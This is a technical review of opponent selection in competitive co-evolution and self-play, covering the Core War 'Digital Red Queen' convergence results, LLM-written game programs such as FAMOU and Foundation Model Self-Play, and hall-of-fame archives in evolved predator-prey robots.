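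An archive limited to the last K champions is a training set of this kind, with K members. In a spinning-top game, a short history would be enough once the champions had passed the widest part, and their behaviour would have less and less room to vary. Simulations on the sampled agents mostly supported this. Training against small sets cycled, and training against sets above a critical size almost always reached the strongest strategies, though in the disc game no size was enough.

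The theorem requires each new strategy to beat every member of the set, whereas Digital Red Queen only searches for the highest score in a joint battle. Still, the account would explain why generality rose even with a short history and why separate runs came to behave alike.

### Doubts about the narrow top

The narrow top is a hypothesis, but Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long cycles exist lower down. Their proof uses strategies that spend the opening moves signalling an identity number to each other. A prearranged table then determines which player should win, and both play accordingly. With enough time to signal, such strategies can produce any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in Go. These strategies are poor because they lose deliberately whenever the table assigns them a loss, so the proof doesn't show how varied strong play is.

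The way the researchers sampled agents may also have made the strongest ones look less varied. A search program chooses some moves at random when it can't search to the end of the game, so copies with different random seeds play differently. Copies that can search to the end don't need random moves and play identically, so when the researchers removed duplicates, fewer distinct agents remained among those that search deepest. Other perfect strategies may exist that this kind of program never plays.

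For StarCraft II, the paper used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. It acknowledges that the shape partly reflects how those agents arose. Each new agent trained to beat the earlier ones, so the earliest lose to nearly everyone. Core War champions have the same kind of history, so a lack of cycles among them is poor evidence that the game itself has few cycles among strong programs.

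The effect can also run the other way, with similarity among agents reducing cycles. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) shows that groups of similar agents can be expected to form a nearly perfect ranking. This is because a smooth advantage function is nearly linear over a small enough range of traits, and a game with a linear advantage function has no cycles. If Core War champions became alike for some unrelated reason, cycles among them would probably become rarer.

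In some games, the clusters don't shrink as skill increases. In Blotto, where two players divide their troops between several battlefields, the clusters keep growing because a strong player has to randomize among more and more ways of dividing the troops. Kuhn poker, a card game with a three-card deck, seems to follow a similar pattern. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that small samples can mislead. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the best move.

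Nobody appears to have measured the shape of Core War in this way, though the 317 test programs would be a good start. Playing each of them against every other would take 50,086 pairings, about as many as measuring the generality of 158 champions.

Even if Core War is shaped like a top, the champions may not have been skilled enough to get near the point. An average specialist defeats or ties about 28% of human programs. As a lineage improves, it should first pass through the widest part of the top, where the theory predicts more variety. The fall in variance would fit the theory better if most champions finished well above the average human program. At least one did, but Kumar and colleagues don't say how many others came close.

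### The fading influence of the starting program

The runs differ in their starting programs, so anything that weakens the influence of those programs will make the runs more alike. A growing archive does this because the starting program is the only opponent in round 1 but one of t opponents in round t. The calculation below, which is not from the Core War study, gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be.

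If a champion's behaviour depends linearly on the average of its opponents, the starting program's direct influence in round t would be proportional to 1/t, and the variance it causes across runs would be proportional to 1/t². By round 10, that part of the variance would have fallen to a hundredth of its initial level, even if the game has no attractor.

This ignores indirect influence, since later champions evolve against early champions that evolved against the starting program. If a champion's behaviour shifts by half as much as the average of its opponents, the variance due to the starting program is still about an eighth of its initial level in round 10. If champions tend to do the opposite of what their opponents do, the variance falls faster than 1/t².

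Dilution acts early, so researchers can recognise it by its timing. The table shows how much of the total fall in variance over 20 rounds would have happened by rounds 2, 5 and 10.

| Model of the fall in variance | By round 2 | By round 5 | By round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve | 23% | 54% | 77% |
| Direct and indirect dilution | 47% | 81% | 93% |
| Direct dilution only | 75% | 96% | 99% |

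If the variance kept falling noticeably after round 10, dilution could explain little of that later fall. Dilution better explains the slowdown within runs, which Kumar and colleagues say they partly expected because each new champion changes the set of opponents less than the one before.

The runs at K = 1 offer another test of dilution, because their archive doesn't grow. If the starting program remains an opponent throughout, as the description by Donaghy and Rastogi suggests, it makes up half of the opposition from round 2 onwards, so its direct influence drops once and then stays the same. A steady fall in variance at K = 1 would therefore count against dilution. If the starting program drops out instead, the test is less clear, because each champion responds only to the last one and the starting program's influence may fade gradually.

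Neither dilution nor forgetting removes the differences that arise by chance, because the language model's suggestions and the random starting positions differ between runs in every round. If nothing else makes the runs more alike, the variance should fall to the level these differences sustain and stay there.

### Limits on the scores

Phenotypes might also converge because scores have a maximum. When every champion beats nearly every test program, their results can't differ much. Kumar and colleagues don't estimate the size of this effect, but it is easy to do. If each duel is either won or lost, and any champion beats any test program with probability p, the variance across runs is p(1 − p) for each test program.

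The variance is 0.20 at p = 0.28, the generality of a typical specialist. It rises to 0.25 at p = 0.5, returns to 0.20 at p = 0.72 and falls to 0.16 at p = 0.80. Rising skill would therefore make the runs more different at first. The variance would drop below its starting level only if average generality passed 72%, and even at 80% it would be just about a fifth lower.

The estimate changes if some test programs are much easier to beat than others. The variance is 0.25 if champions have a 50% chance of beating every test program, but only 0.09 if they have a 90% chance against half of the programs and a 10% chance against the rest, even though their average win rate is the same. In the second case, however, champions from different runs mostly beat the same opponents, which is the similarity that needs explaining.

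Ties could have a larger effect. A program that is hard to kill but rarely kills anything gets many scores of exactly 1. If wins score 2, losses score 0 and both are equally common, the variance is 1 minus the share of ties. If ties rose from none to half of all duels, the variance would halve. Generality would also rise, because it counts ties as successes. A shift towards durable programs could therefore produce both of the study's main trends without any program getting better at winning. The strongest program printed in the paper doesn't fit this explanation, because it ties only 14 of its 317 duels. Counting wins and ties separately in each round would show whether typical champions fit it.

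### One author for every program

GPT-4.1 mini wrote or rewrote all the evolved programs, using the same prompts and example programs in every run. Its tendencies could make separate runs alike even if Core War itself favours no particular behaviour, so an apparent attractor of the game may depend on the model. Czarnecki and colleagues say more generally that knowledge built into agents, for instance by imitating human players, lets them start higher up the spinning top but also restricts the strategies they can use.

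There is some evidence that programs written by the same model overlap. Donaghy and Rastogi ran four searches side by side and passed each round's champions between them. When all four used the same model, only 9% to 35% of the champions a search received filled an empty cell in its MAP-Elites grid, depending on the model. With four different models, 42% to 48% did. However, the grid records only two features of behaviour, and a program can fill an empty cell without differing much in its results against test opponents.

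The same model wrote the programs in every run, but its biases would explain why the runs grew more alike only if their effect built up over the rounds. A constant bias would make the runs similar from round 1. The effect would have to build up as the model rewrites its own earlier work and the influence of the human starting program fades. We would then expect the source code to become more alike too, but its measured variance stayed flat. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the embeddings used to measure variance may pick up a lot of irrelevant text.

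Using several models might not remove the bias either, because language models share some habits. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine models from different developers write interactive puzzles for one another. Eight of the nine used parity rules, which depend on whether a number is odd or even, without being asked to. Random mutation of Redcode would be a cleaner comparison. Kumar and colleagues note that their method can work without a language model, but the search would be much slower.

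### How biologists separate adaptation, chance and history

Biologists have faced a similar problem when separate populations evolve similar traits, because the cause may be natural selection, a shared ancestor or luck. In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Michael Travisano and colleagues dealt with this by evolving several populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from each of several different ancestors, all in the same new environment.

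The design divides evolution into three parts. Adaptation is the average change from the ancestors to their descendants. History is the variation between groups of populations with different ancestors. Chance is the variation between populations with the same ancestor, which differ only in the random events since they were separated. For population j descended from ancestor i, the final value of a trait is

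yᵢⱼ = m + hᵢ + cᵢⱼ,

where m is the overall mean, hᵢ the effect of the ancestor and cᵢⱼ the effect of chance.

The populations reached similar fitness whatever their ancestry. Cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness, depended more on history and chance. The Core War results look much the same if we treat phenotype as the counterpart of fitness and source code as the counterpart of cell size. Selection acts on how a program performs in battle and only indirectly on its code, so many different programs can do equally well.

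In experiments with digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, the effects of history don't always disappear. Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami moved evolved populations into new environments in *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution* (2004). The populations adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness, especially when the new environment resembled the old one. The starting point also mattered in *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* (2003), where strains competing directly commonly became fitter if they started at the base of a fitness peak, with plenty of room to improve.

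The Core War study has 96 starting programs but only one run from each at a given history length. Its phenotype variance therefore mixes the effect of the starting program with chance, and the data cannot show which of them declined. Running 24 starting programs four times each would separate the two without adding any runs. Running eight starting programs four times each with three language models would also take 96 runs, and would show how much the behavior depends on the model. The explanations for the convergence predict different results in these experiments.

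| Explanation | Differences between starting programs | Differences between repeated runs | Differences between language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best general-purpose behaviour | shrink | shrink | shrink |
| Dilution by the archive | shrink early, mainly at large K | may persist | may persist |
| Score ceiling or more ties | shrink | shrink | shrink |
| Habits of one language model | shrink | shrink | persist |

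The falling variance in the table could come from a general-purpose behaviour or from limits on the scores. To test this, researchers could choose a harder set of test programs for each later round, so that the average champion always wins, ties and loses the same shares of its duels. If the variance still fell, the limits on the scores could not be the cause. Even if a general-purpose behaviour then remained the best explanation, the result would not show that runs converge in other games. In cooperative games, for instance, separate runs often settle on incompatible conventions.

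The study lacks control runs with the starting program as the only opponent throughout, which would help here too. The same language model would still rewrite the code in every round, but there would be no later opponents to dilute the starting program's influence or push the champions to become generalists. If these runs became as similar as the originals, the most likely cause would be the model's tendency to write similar code.

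## Language-model-written programs with richer sets of opponents

In *Digital Red Queen*, a Core War program trains against earlier champions from its own run, all written by the same language model. If the model rarely writes a certain kind of attack, its champions rarely face one, however long the archive grows. Researchers have tried to make the opponents more varied in several ways, such as exchanging champions between searches or keeping opponents because they are unusual. These methods usually change other things too, so it is often unclear how much of an improvement comes from the opponents.

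### Exchanging champions between models

When Donaghy and Rastogi passed champions between four Core War searches, each search added the champions it received to its opponents. If a champion's cell in the search's MAP-Elites grid was empty, the search also put the champion there and could evolve it further.

The experiment compared one search working alone, four searches using the same model, and four searches using different models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A lone search made 250 model calls per round and each search in a group of four made 62, so the totals were almost equal. The table shows the average peak generality of each model's champions. The last two columns show niche novelty, the share of received champions that filled an empty cell.

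| Model | Generality, alone | Generality, four copies | Generality, mixed group | Novelty, four copies | Novelty, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 35% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 12% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 9% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% | 14% | 44% |

Every model did best in the mixed group. Exchanging champions between copies of one model brought no gain on average. Generality was 69.7% across the four models, compared with 70.6% for searches run alone. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with three copies of themselves than alone. But each copy made a quarter as many calls as a search run alone, so the shorter search may have offset a benefit from the exchange.

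The samples are very small. The paper doesn't state the number of runs, but its averages and standard deviations fit two runs for most of the searches working alone, one for GPT-5.2, and three for the mixed group. They also fit scores in steps of five percentage points, which a test set of 20 programs would produce. If so, the mixed group's lead of 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 amounts to half a test program. Each score is also the peak across rounds, selected on the same test programs, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

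Donaghy and Rastogi attribute the mixed group's advantage to the diversity of the models, but the models' strength could also explain it. The worse a model did with copies of itself, the more it gained from joining the mixed group. The gain was 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, 6.7 for GPT-5.2 and 16.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. We would expect this pattern if the weaker models mainly benefited from receiving better programs to fight and modify. Giving Claude Haiku 4.5 three partners that all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 would help separate the two explanations. If Haiku did as well with those partners as in the mixed group, diversity would not be the main cause.

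### What the grids show about a shared model

The grids give the clearest evidence for diversity. When Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four final grids of each group, keeping the best program in each cell, the mixed group filled 80.6% of the cells. Four copies of one model filled 59.0%, slightly less than the 63.0% filled by one search alone.

This and the low novelty of champions from copies of the same model suggest that each model has a limited repertoire, which it largely repeats in separate searches. An archive written by one model may therefore contain far fewer kinds of opponent than entries.

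Champions exchanged in the mixed group were also the best programs of their searches, yet for three of the four models they filled an empty cell at least three times as often. This counts against another possible explanation for low novelty, that strong programs tend to fall in the same part of the grid whichever model writes them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated itself much less than the others, so the effect seems to depend on the model. The experiment did not include GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the programs in the original study.

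Donaghy and Rastogi also report a quality-diversity score (QD-Score), which is the total fitness of the programs in all filled cells. In their table, the score is 20.46 for a search alone, 29.85 for four copies and 45.90 for the mixed group. However, according to a caption in the same paper, the four copies stay ahead of the mixed group through the final round, which contradicts the table. Donaghy and Rastogi also write that the four copies have higher fitness per cell, but dividing the table's scores by coverage gives a value about 12% higher for the mixed group.

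Even with the right numbers, a higher QD-Score (though not higher coverage) could partly reflect larger battles, unless all programs were scored against the same opponents. A program's maximum fitness in a joint battle equals the number of programs taking part, and searches that exchange champions have more opponents.

### Extra weight for the hardest opponent

Fictitious play gives every past opponent the same weight, so an agent can do well on average while always losing to one of them. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated sea vehicles. Their system, FAMOU, has a language model rewrite complete strategies, each a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines. The search starts from four handwritten strategies.

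When the search finds a new champion, FAMOU adds it to the opponents. Later candidates play separate games against the original opponents and all earlier champions, and their fitness is a weighted average:

F(c) = w₁ · m(c, o₁) + w₂ · m(c, o₂) + … + wₙ · m(c, oₙ).

Here m(c, oᵢ) is candidate c's win rate, or a measure of its points, against opponent oᵢ. FAMOU then doubles the weight w of the opponent against which the champion has its lowest win rate, and multiplies the other weights by (1 − 2w)/(1 − w) so that the weights still add up to 1.

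With five equally weighted opponents, for example, the hardest one's weight doubles from 20% to 40%, and the others fall to 15% each. If the same opponent is still the hardest next time, its weight rises to 80% and the others fall to 5% each. A third doubling is impossible, because the weight would exceed 100%. Repeated doubling therefore brings the search close to training against a single opponent, which an archive is meant to avoid. A related method, used to train StarCraft II agents, chooses difficult opponents more often.

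FAMOU also has to identify the hardest opponent accurately. During the search, each candidate plays only three games against each opponent. In preliminary tests, scores from three games had a correlation of just 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so they were a poor measure of a strategy's strength. FAMOU therefore plays 20 games per opponent before it confirms a champion.

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other systems for evolving programs, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept the same opponents throughout. They ran each system three times for 400 iterations and tested the resulting programs against five opponents used in training and five held-out ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, FAMOU won 61.7% of its games against the held-out opponents, compared with 34.2% for ShinkaEvolve and 31.2% for OpenEvolve. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 53.0%, 33.5%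 and 26.2%.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ShinkaEvolve won 78.0% of its games against the training opponents and FAMOU won 74.3%. Choosing by those games alone would have meant picking the strategy that did much worse against new opponents. The held-out strategies were handwritten and shared some ideas with the training opponents, such as assigning roles by auction, so they don't test generality very severely. But a FAMOU strategy also came first in the hardware round-robin and third in the simulation part of a 2026 competition, where it faced other teams' entries.

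### How much the added champions contributed

FAMOU differs from the other systems in more than its opponents. To see which parts mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time in runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score below combines win rate (70%) and winning margin (30%) over all ten test opponents.

| Version of FAMOU | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.521 |
| New champions not added to the opponents | 0.450 |
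| Hardest opponent not given extra weight | 0.424 |
| No 20-game tests during the search | 0.385 |
| All three removed | 0.432 |

Leaving out the champions lowered the score by 0.071 (p = 0.084). Each of these results comes from a single run, and the standard deviation across three runs of the complete system was 0.108. The p-value doesn't account for this variation, because it was calculated from win rates against the ten test opponents within one pair of runs, so it is unclear whether the growing archive helped. Removing the 20-game tests lowered the score most, which suggests that measuring results accurately may matter at least as much as choosing good opponents.

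Even with all three parts removed, FAMOU scored 0.432, compared with averages of 0.319 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.257 for OpenEvolve with the same model. If that single run was typical, more than half of FAMOU's lead comes from other features, such as how it picks programs to rewrite or how it words its prompts. The comparison gave each system the same number of iterations but not the same amount of computing. FAMOU played many extra games to confirm champions and to test candidates against a growing set of opponents. The other systems might have closed some of the gap if they had used as much computing, through longer searches or more accurate tests.

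### Looking for quality, novelty or both

A search can also collect varied opponents deliberately. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tested this in Car Tag, a chase on an unlimited flat surface. The pursuer is faster than the evader but can't turn sharply, whereas the evader can change direction instantly. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader, and each side's score depends on how long the chase lasts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side in every run.

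The researchers compared four ways of using the model:

- Vanilla self-play keeps one pursuer and one evader. The model sees both programs and the result of their match, and tries to improve each in turn.
- Novelty search keeps every program that differs enough from those already collected, however badly it plays.
- Quality-diversity self-play also keeps every new type of program, but when a program resembles an existing one, the two compete and only the better one stays.
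- The open-loop baseline asks the model for a new program without telling it how the previous one performed.

In the novelty and quality-diversity versions, the prompt includes a randomly chosen program from each side, the result of a match between them, and a few similar programs. To judge novelty, the search uses text embeddings of the code to find the new program's nearest neighbours in the collection. The language model then decides whether the program is really different from them. Researchers don't have to choose the axes of a grid in advance, as they do with the Core War method.

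The two methods that sought novelty covered significantly more of a map of program types than the other two. The results for quality were much less clear. Dharna and colleagues entered the best pursuer and evader from each method in a tournament with human-designed programs. Only quality-diversity self-play had a strong program on both sides, and vanilla self-play produced the highest-rated evader, but the differences between methods could have been due to chance. Quality-diversity self-play came first on a score combining quality and variety, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders. Each method was run only three times.

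The open-loop baseline also produced pursuers that beat some of the human designs, although the model got no information about results. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already knew good pursuit algorithms from textbooks and public code. If so, Car Tag is a poor test of how much opponents help, because the model can write a strong program without learning from them.

The map of program types is also limited because it measures differences in code rather than behavior. In Core War, the champions' code stayed equally varied while their results against test programs became more alike. A collection of Car Tag programs could likewise contain many algorithms that lead to similar chases. The paper's examples show a variety of paths, but not how many different weaknesses the collection would expose in a new opponent.

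### Choosing opponents by the problems they pose

Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites addresses this more directly by looking at which opponents a strategy beats. It evolves two sides in turn. While one side evolves, the other provides a fixed set of opponents, and the search keeps a separate grid of varied solutions for each opponent. It then selects some of those solutions as the fixed opponents for the next generation, in which the other side evolves.

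The first version, in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025), grouped solutions by behaviour and took the best from each group. But a solution's behaviour and score depend on its opponent, so a good score may only mean that the opponent was easy. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), Anne, Turati and colleagues therefore compared this rule with three others. Ranking has every solution play all 50 previous opponents and orders those opponents from easiest to hardest for that solution. It then groups solutions with similar orderings and picks the one with the best average score from each group. Pareto favours solutions that no other solution matches against every opponent, and the third rule picks solutions at random.

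The programs here were small neural networks changed by random mutation, not by a language model. The researchers ran each method 20 times in each of three games: Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase much like Car Tag, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. Ranking and Pareto used a third of their game evaluations for tournaments, and the other methods used the same number for more search. This makes the comparison fairer than FAMOU's, where the total amount of computing differed.

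The table shows the cats' median scores against mice from all the runs. A score above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse.

| How the search chose opponents | Win rate of the best cat | Worst score of the most robust cat | Worst score when the best cat plays each mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 56.7% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Pareto | 52.6% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | 42.0% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Random | 39.5% | 0.35 | 0.48 |

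Choosing opponents that behaved differently was not significantly better than choosing them at random. Choosing opponents that were difficult for different solutions raised the best cat's win rate by about 15 percentage points. The effect on mice was much smaller, with win rates of about 85% to 88% under all four methods. Anne and colleagues also used ranking to pick the final set from every method's last generation. Ranking still did better, so its advantage came at least partly from better opponents during the search.

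The last two columns show the difference between one robust agent and a set of specialists. Let f(s, o) be the score of solution s against opponent o. The two measures are

robustness = maxₛ minₒ f(s, o)  and  expertise = minₒ maxₛ f(s, o).

Robustness requires choosing one solution before knowing the opponent, while expertise allows a different choice for each opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, but a player who has all three moves available and knows the opponent's choice can always win. Similarly, for each mouse in the test, at least one of the cats evolved with Ranking could catch it, but no single cat could catch them all.

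Anne and colleagues describe this as the main difference from self-play, which searches for the most robust solution. Their method searches for many ways to win, so the resulting set of specialists is useful for finding weaknesses or for supplying another agent with varied opponents. Anyone deploying a single agent would still need to recognise the opponent and pick the right specialist, or train a more general agent against the set.

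The method also takes its opponents only from the other side's latest generation, rather than from a growing history, but it uses 50 of them. The experiments show that how these 50 are chosen matters, but they don't test whether including opponents from older generations would help.

### Summarising past opponents in words

In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to summarise past opponents, which avoids playing against every one of them. Each agent is a policy written as plain-language instructions for playing a game. In each round, the model combines all of a player's past policies into one, then writes a new policy for the other player that is meant to beat the combined one. After four rounds, the model summarises each player's policies once more to produce the final result.

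The researchers tried the method on 13 games and negotiations, using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write the policies and to play. To measure robustness, they froze each policy and gave another model ten rounds to write a better counter-policy, with four matches per round. A policy's robustness was its lowest average score in any round, where a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. This tests each policy against a dedicated adversary, but with only four matches per round, bad luck can affect the lowest score.

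The version with summaries had an average robustness of 0.421, compared with 0.374 for a version that responded only to the opponent's latest policy. In a tournament between methods, the two versions scored 0.533 and 0.491 on average. The strongest competing method, which reasons explicitly about what the opponent expects, had a robustness of only 0.369, but its tournament score of 0.527 was too close to 0.533 to tell which method was better there. Remembering past policies seems to have helped mainly against opponents that adapt.

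The repeated prisoner's dilemma was a large exception. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to stay silent or testify against each other, and testifying earns a higher score in any single round, whatever the other player does. The version without summaries soon learned to always testify. Its robustness was 0.469 and its tournament score 0.899, compared with 0.125 and 0.500 for the version with summaries. When one move is always best, drawing on older policies only leads to worse play. Leaving this game out widens the average robustness advantage of summaries from about 0.05 to 0.08.

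A summary of past strategies can lose information that fictitious play relies on, by replacing the mixture with a single compromise. Suppose that in a sealed-bid auction, half of an opponent's past policies bid 10 and half bid 50. The item is worth 60 to the other player, who pays their own bid if they win. The best response to the mixture is to bid 11, which wins half the auctions and earns 24.5 on average. If the summary turns the past policies into one that bids 30, the best response appears to be 31. Against the real mixture, a bid of 31 also wins half the auctions but earns only 14.5 on average.

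Shen and colleagues tell the model to treat the past policies as an equal mixture, so a careful summary might describe an opponent that bids 10 half the time and 50 half the time. But they also tell it to look for shared principles and recurring tactics, so it can easily leave out a tactic that appeared in only one policy. Nothing in the summary would then lead the model to defend against it in the next policy, even if it was the only tactic that exposed a serious weakness. A summary can also join the opening of one policy to the ending of another, and a policy that beats this invented opponent may still do badly against either of the originals.

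The final policy has the same problem because it is also a summary, not a random draw from the past policies. A summary might still be more robust than any of the policies it combines if their tactics work well together, but that depends on the game. Shen and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the original policies and draws one for each match. Such a test would show how much of the archive's value the summaries preserve.

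## Evolved predators and prey, where archives were compared with other forms of co-evolution

Researchers in evolutionary computing were choosing between current, old and varied opponents long before language models could write programs. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) traces the use of co-evolution to W. D. Hillis, who in 1990 evolved sorting procedures together with the test data they sorted. Procedures earned points for sorting test cases correctly, and test cases earned points when procedures failed on them, so the tests could get harder as the procedures improved.

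In a system like this, nothing stops a useful opponent from dying out. Once the procedures can handle one kind of test case, that kind may disappear, and later procedures can then lose the ability to handle it without scoring lower.

### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, dealt with this by saving the best individual of every generation in what they called the hall of fame. New individuals had to play against members of the hall of fame as well as against the current generation. Casas compares it to elitism, where a search copies its best individuals unchanged into the next generation. But the hall of fame is used only to improve the tests, whereas in the Core War study old champions could also be ancestors of new programs.

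Old opponents also help when one side gets too far ahead. If every current predator catches every current prey, all the prey get the same score, so selection cannot favor the better ones. Some older, weaker predators will still fail against the better prey, so the scores differ again.

Rosin and Belew proposed two other techniques alongside the hall of fame:

- Competitive fitness sharing gives each opponent a fixed number of points, which everyone who beats it must split. If nine players beat opponent A and only one beats opponent B, each win over A is worth a ninth of a point and the win over B is worth a whole point. A player with a rare skill can therefore survive even if it loses most of its games.
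- Shared sampling picks a small set of test opponents with different strengths. It starts with the one that won most often in the previous generation, then adds others that beat the players it lost to.

They tested the techniques on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles, and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Neither game involves chance, so one match is enough to compare two strategies that always choose the same move in the same position. Results from chases between robots, which are noisier, were less favourable to the hall of fame.

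### Robots that rediscovered old strategies

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano evolved the neural networks of two simulated robots in a small square arena. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but sensed only objects within a few centimetres. A chase ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 steps, and the winner scored 1 and the loser 0. The researchers ran the experiment ten times, each with 100 individuals per species evolving for 100 generations.

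Performance sometimes rose for a while within a run and then dropped suddenly, but the average over the ten runs didn't rise. In every run, the predators kept returning to the same two kinds of strategy. A good strategy disappeared when another did better against the current prey, and came back after the prey had changed.

These robots already trained against a short archive, the champions of the previous ten generations. In Core War, a history of that length was associated with far fewer cycles. But a Core War round is a complete search for a new champion, while a robot generation is a single step of selection and mutation. Miconi and Channon point out in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that champions from neighbouring generations tend to be similar once evolution stabilises, so ten of them may offer little variety.

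Testing against all earlier champions reduced the cycling, but Nolfi and Floreano warned that it leaves "less and less pressure" to beat current opponents. By generation 100, the ten latest champions make up about a tenth of the hall of fame. A robot can then raise its score by doing slightly better against many old opponents, even if it gets worse against the newest ones.

In a more complex version of the experiment, robots evolved with the hall of fame were better at beating opponents from their own past, but did worse when they met robots evolved with the ten-generation history. Miconi and Channon attribute this to selection becoming tailored to the history of a single run. Because both groups had an archive, the result is evidence against a complete archive but not against archives in general.

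### Local, historical and global progress

The robots that did well against their own past and badly against outsiders had made one kind of progress without another. Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds:

- Local progress means that new agents do better than their immediate predecessors against current opponents.
- Historical progress means that they do better against opponents from the past.
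- Global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents.

An agent's ordinary training score can't be used to detect any of them reliably, because the opponents change too. If predators and prey improve at the same rate, their scores stay flat. Researchers therefore save agents from many generations and make them play one another afterwards. In the complete version, which Nolfi and Floreano called a master tournament, the best agent of each generation plays the best opponent of every generation.

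The table shows a made-up example. Each number is a predator's score, and the last column contains prey from a separate run.

| Predator | Prey, generation 100 | Prey, generation 200 | Prey, generation 300 | Prey from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Generation 200 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Generation 300 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In this example, predators always score 0.5 against prey of their own generation, so the training scores show no change. But each new generation of predators does better than the last against the same prey. Against the prey of generation 200, for example, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. The predators of generation 200 also do better than those of generation 100 against prey from generation 300, which neither has met. Scores against prey from another run stay at 0.4, so the better results against future opponents,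 which researchers often take as a sign of global progress, are misleading here.

No experiment can include all possible opponents, so global progress can only be estimated. Opponents from separate runs give a better estimate than future opponents from the same run, which are descended from those the agent trained against and may share their habits. Held-out opponents give a better estimate in other games for the same reason.

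### Four methods with the same computing time

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four ways of choosing opponents. The simulated robots were 17 cm wide and moved in a walled 3 by 3 metre arena, and the prey was slightly faster than the predator. A chase lasted up to 1,000 steps. If the predator caught the prey at step 400, the predator scored 0.6 and the prey 0.4. If the prey escaped, the predator scored 0 and the prey 1.

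All four methods improved a robot's neural network by creating 40 slightly altered copies of it, testing each copy against ten opponents, and using the scores to estimate which direction of change would help. The methods differed in how many networks they evolved and where the ten opponents came from.

| Method | Networks evolved for each species | Source of the ten opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | One | Random draw from the champions of all generations |
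| Maxsolve* | One | Random draw from an archive of at most 25,000, with weaker members removed |
| Archive* | Ten, in separate populations | Random draw from one archive that all ten populations share |
| Generalist | 80, of which ten change at a time | The current opponents that do best against those ten |

Random draws from a complete archive rarely include recent opponents. Ten draws have only about a 10% chance of including any opponent from the newest 1% of the archive, whatever the archive's size. Nolfi and Floreano had warned about this dilution.

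Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run, including the extra chases that the Generalist method needs for its tests. They then took one champion predator and one champion prey from each run and let all 40 predators chase all 40 prey. The next table gives the average scores from *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. With each run divided into ten phases, the last column shows how many phases back from the end the final robots did steadily better against older opponents.

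| Method | Predators | Prey | Steady improvement against older opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 | 4 phases |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 | 4 phases |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 | 3 phases for predators, 5 for prey |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 | All 10 phases |

The Generalist robots did significantly better than all the others. According to the paper's abstract, only this method could produce global progress during evolution, yet all four methods led to global progress in the long term. The results support the narrower claim that robots improved overall under all four methods, but improved in every phase only under the Generalist method. With the other three, improvements were more frequent than setbacks, but the paper doesn't include counts of either.

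The evidence for global progress over time comes from master tournaments, in which agents face past and future opponents from their own run. Only the final champions met opponents from other runs. Those matches show clearly which method ended up best, but not whether each method improved steadily against such opponents.

Archive* is the most useful comparison for judging what makes an archive effective. It uses the same sampling rule and total computing time as the plain Archive method, so each of its ten populations gets about a tenth of the training. Its lead over the plain Archive method was still nearly half as large as the Generalist method's. A likely reason is that ten populations fill the archive with more varied opponents. Archive* may also have gained a little from having more robots to choose from when picking each champion.

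The study didn't test the Archive method with only the archive removed, so it can't show how much the archive contributes.

### What the Generalist method adds

The plain Archive method keeps every change that it estimates will help, even if the change helps only against the ten opponents of that generation. A later draw of opponents may correct the mistake, but only gradually. After 20 generations of training, the Generalist method tests the changed robots against all 80 current opponents, and it adds a robot to the population only if that robot outperforms one of the worst robots there.

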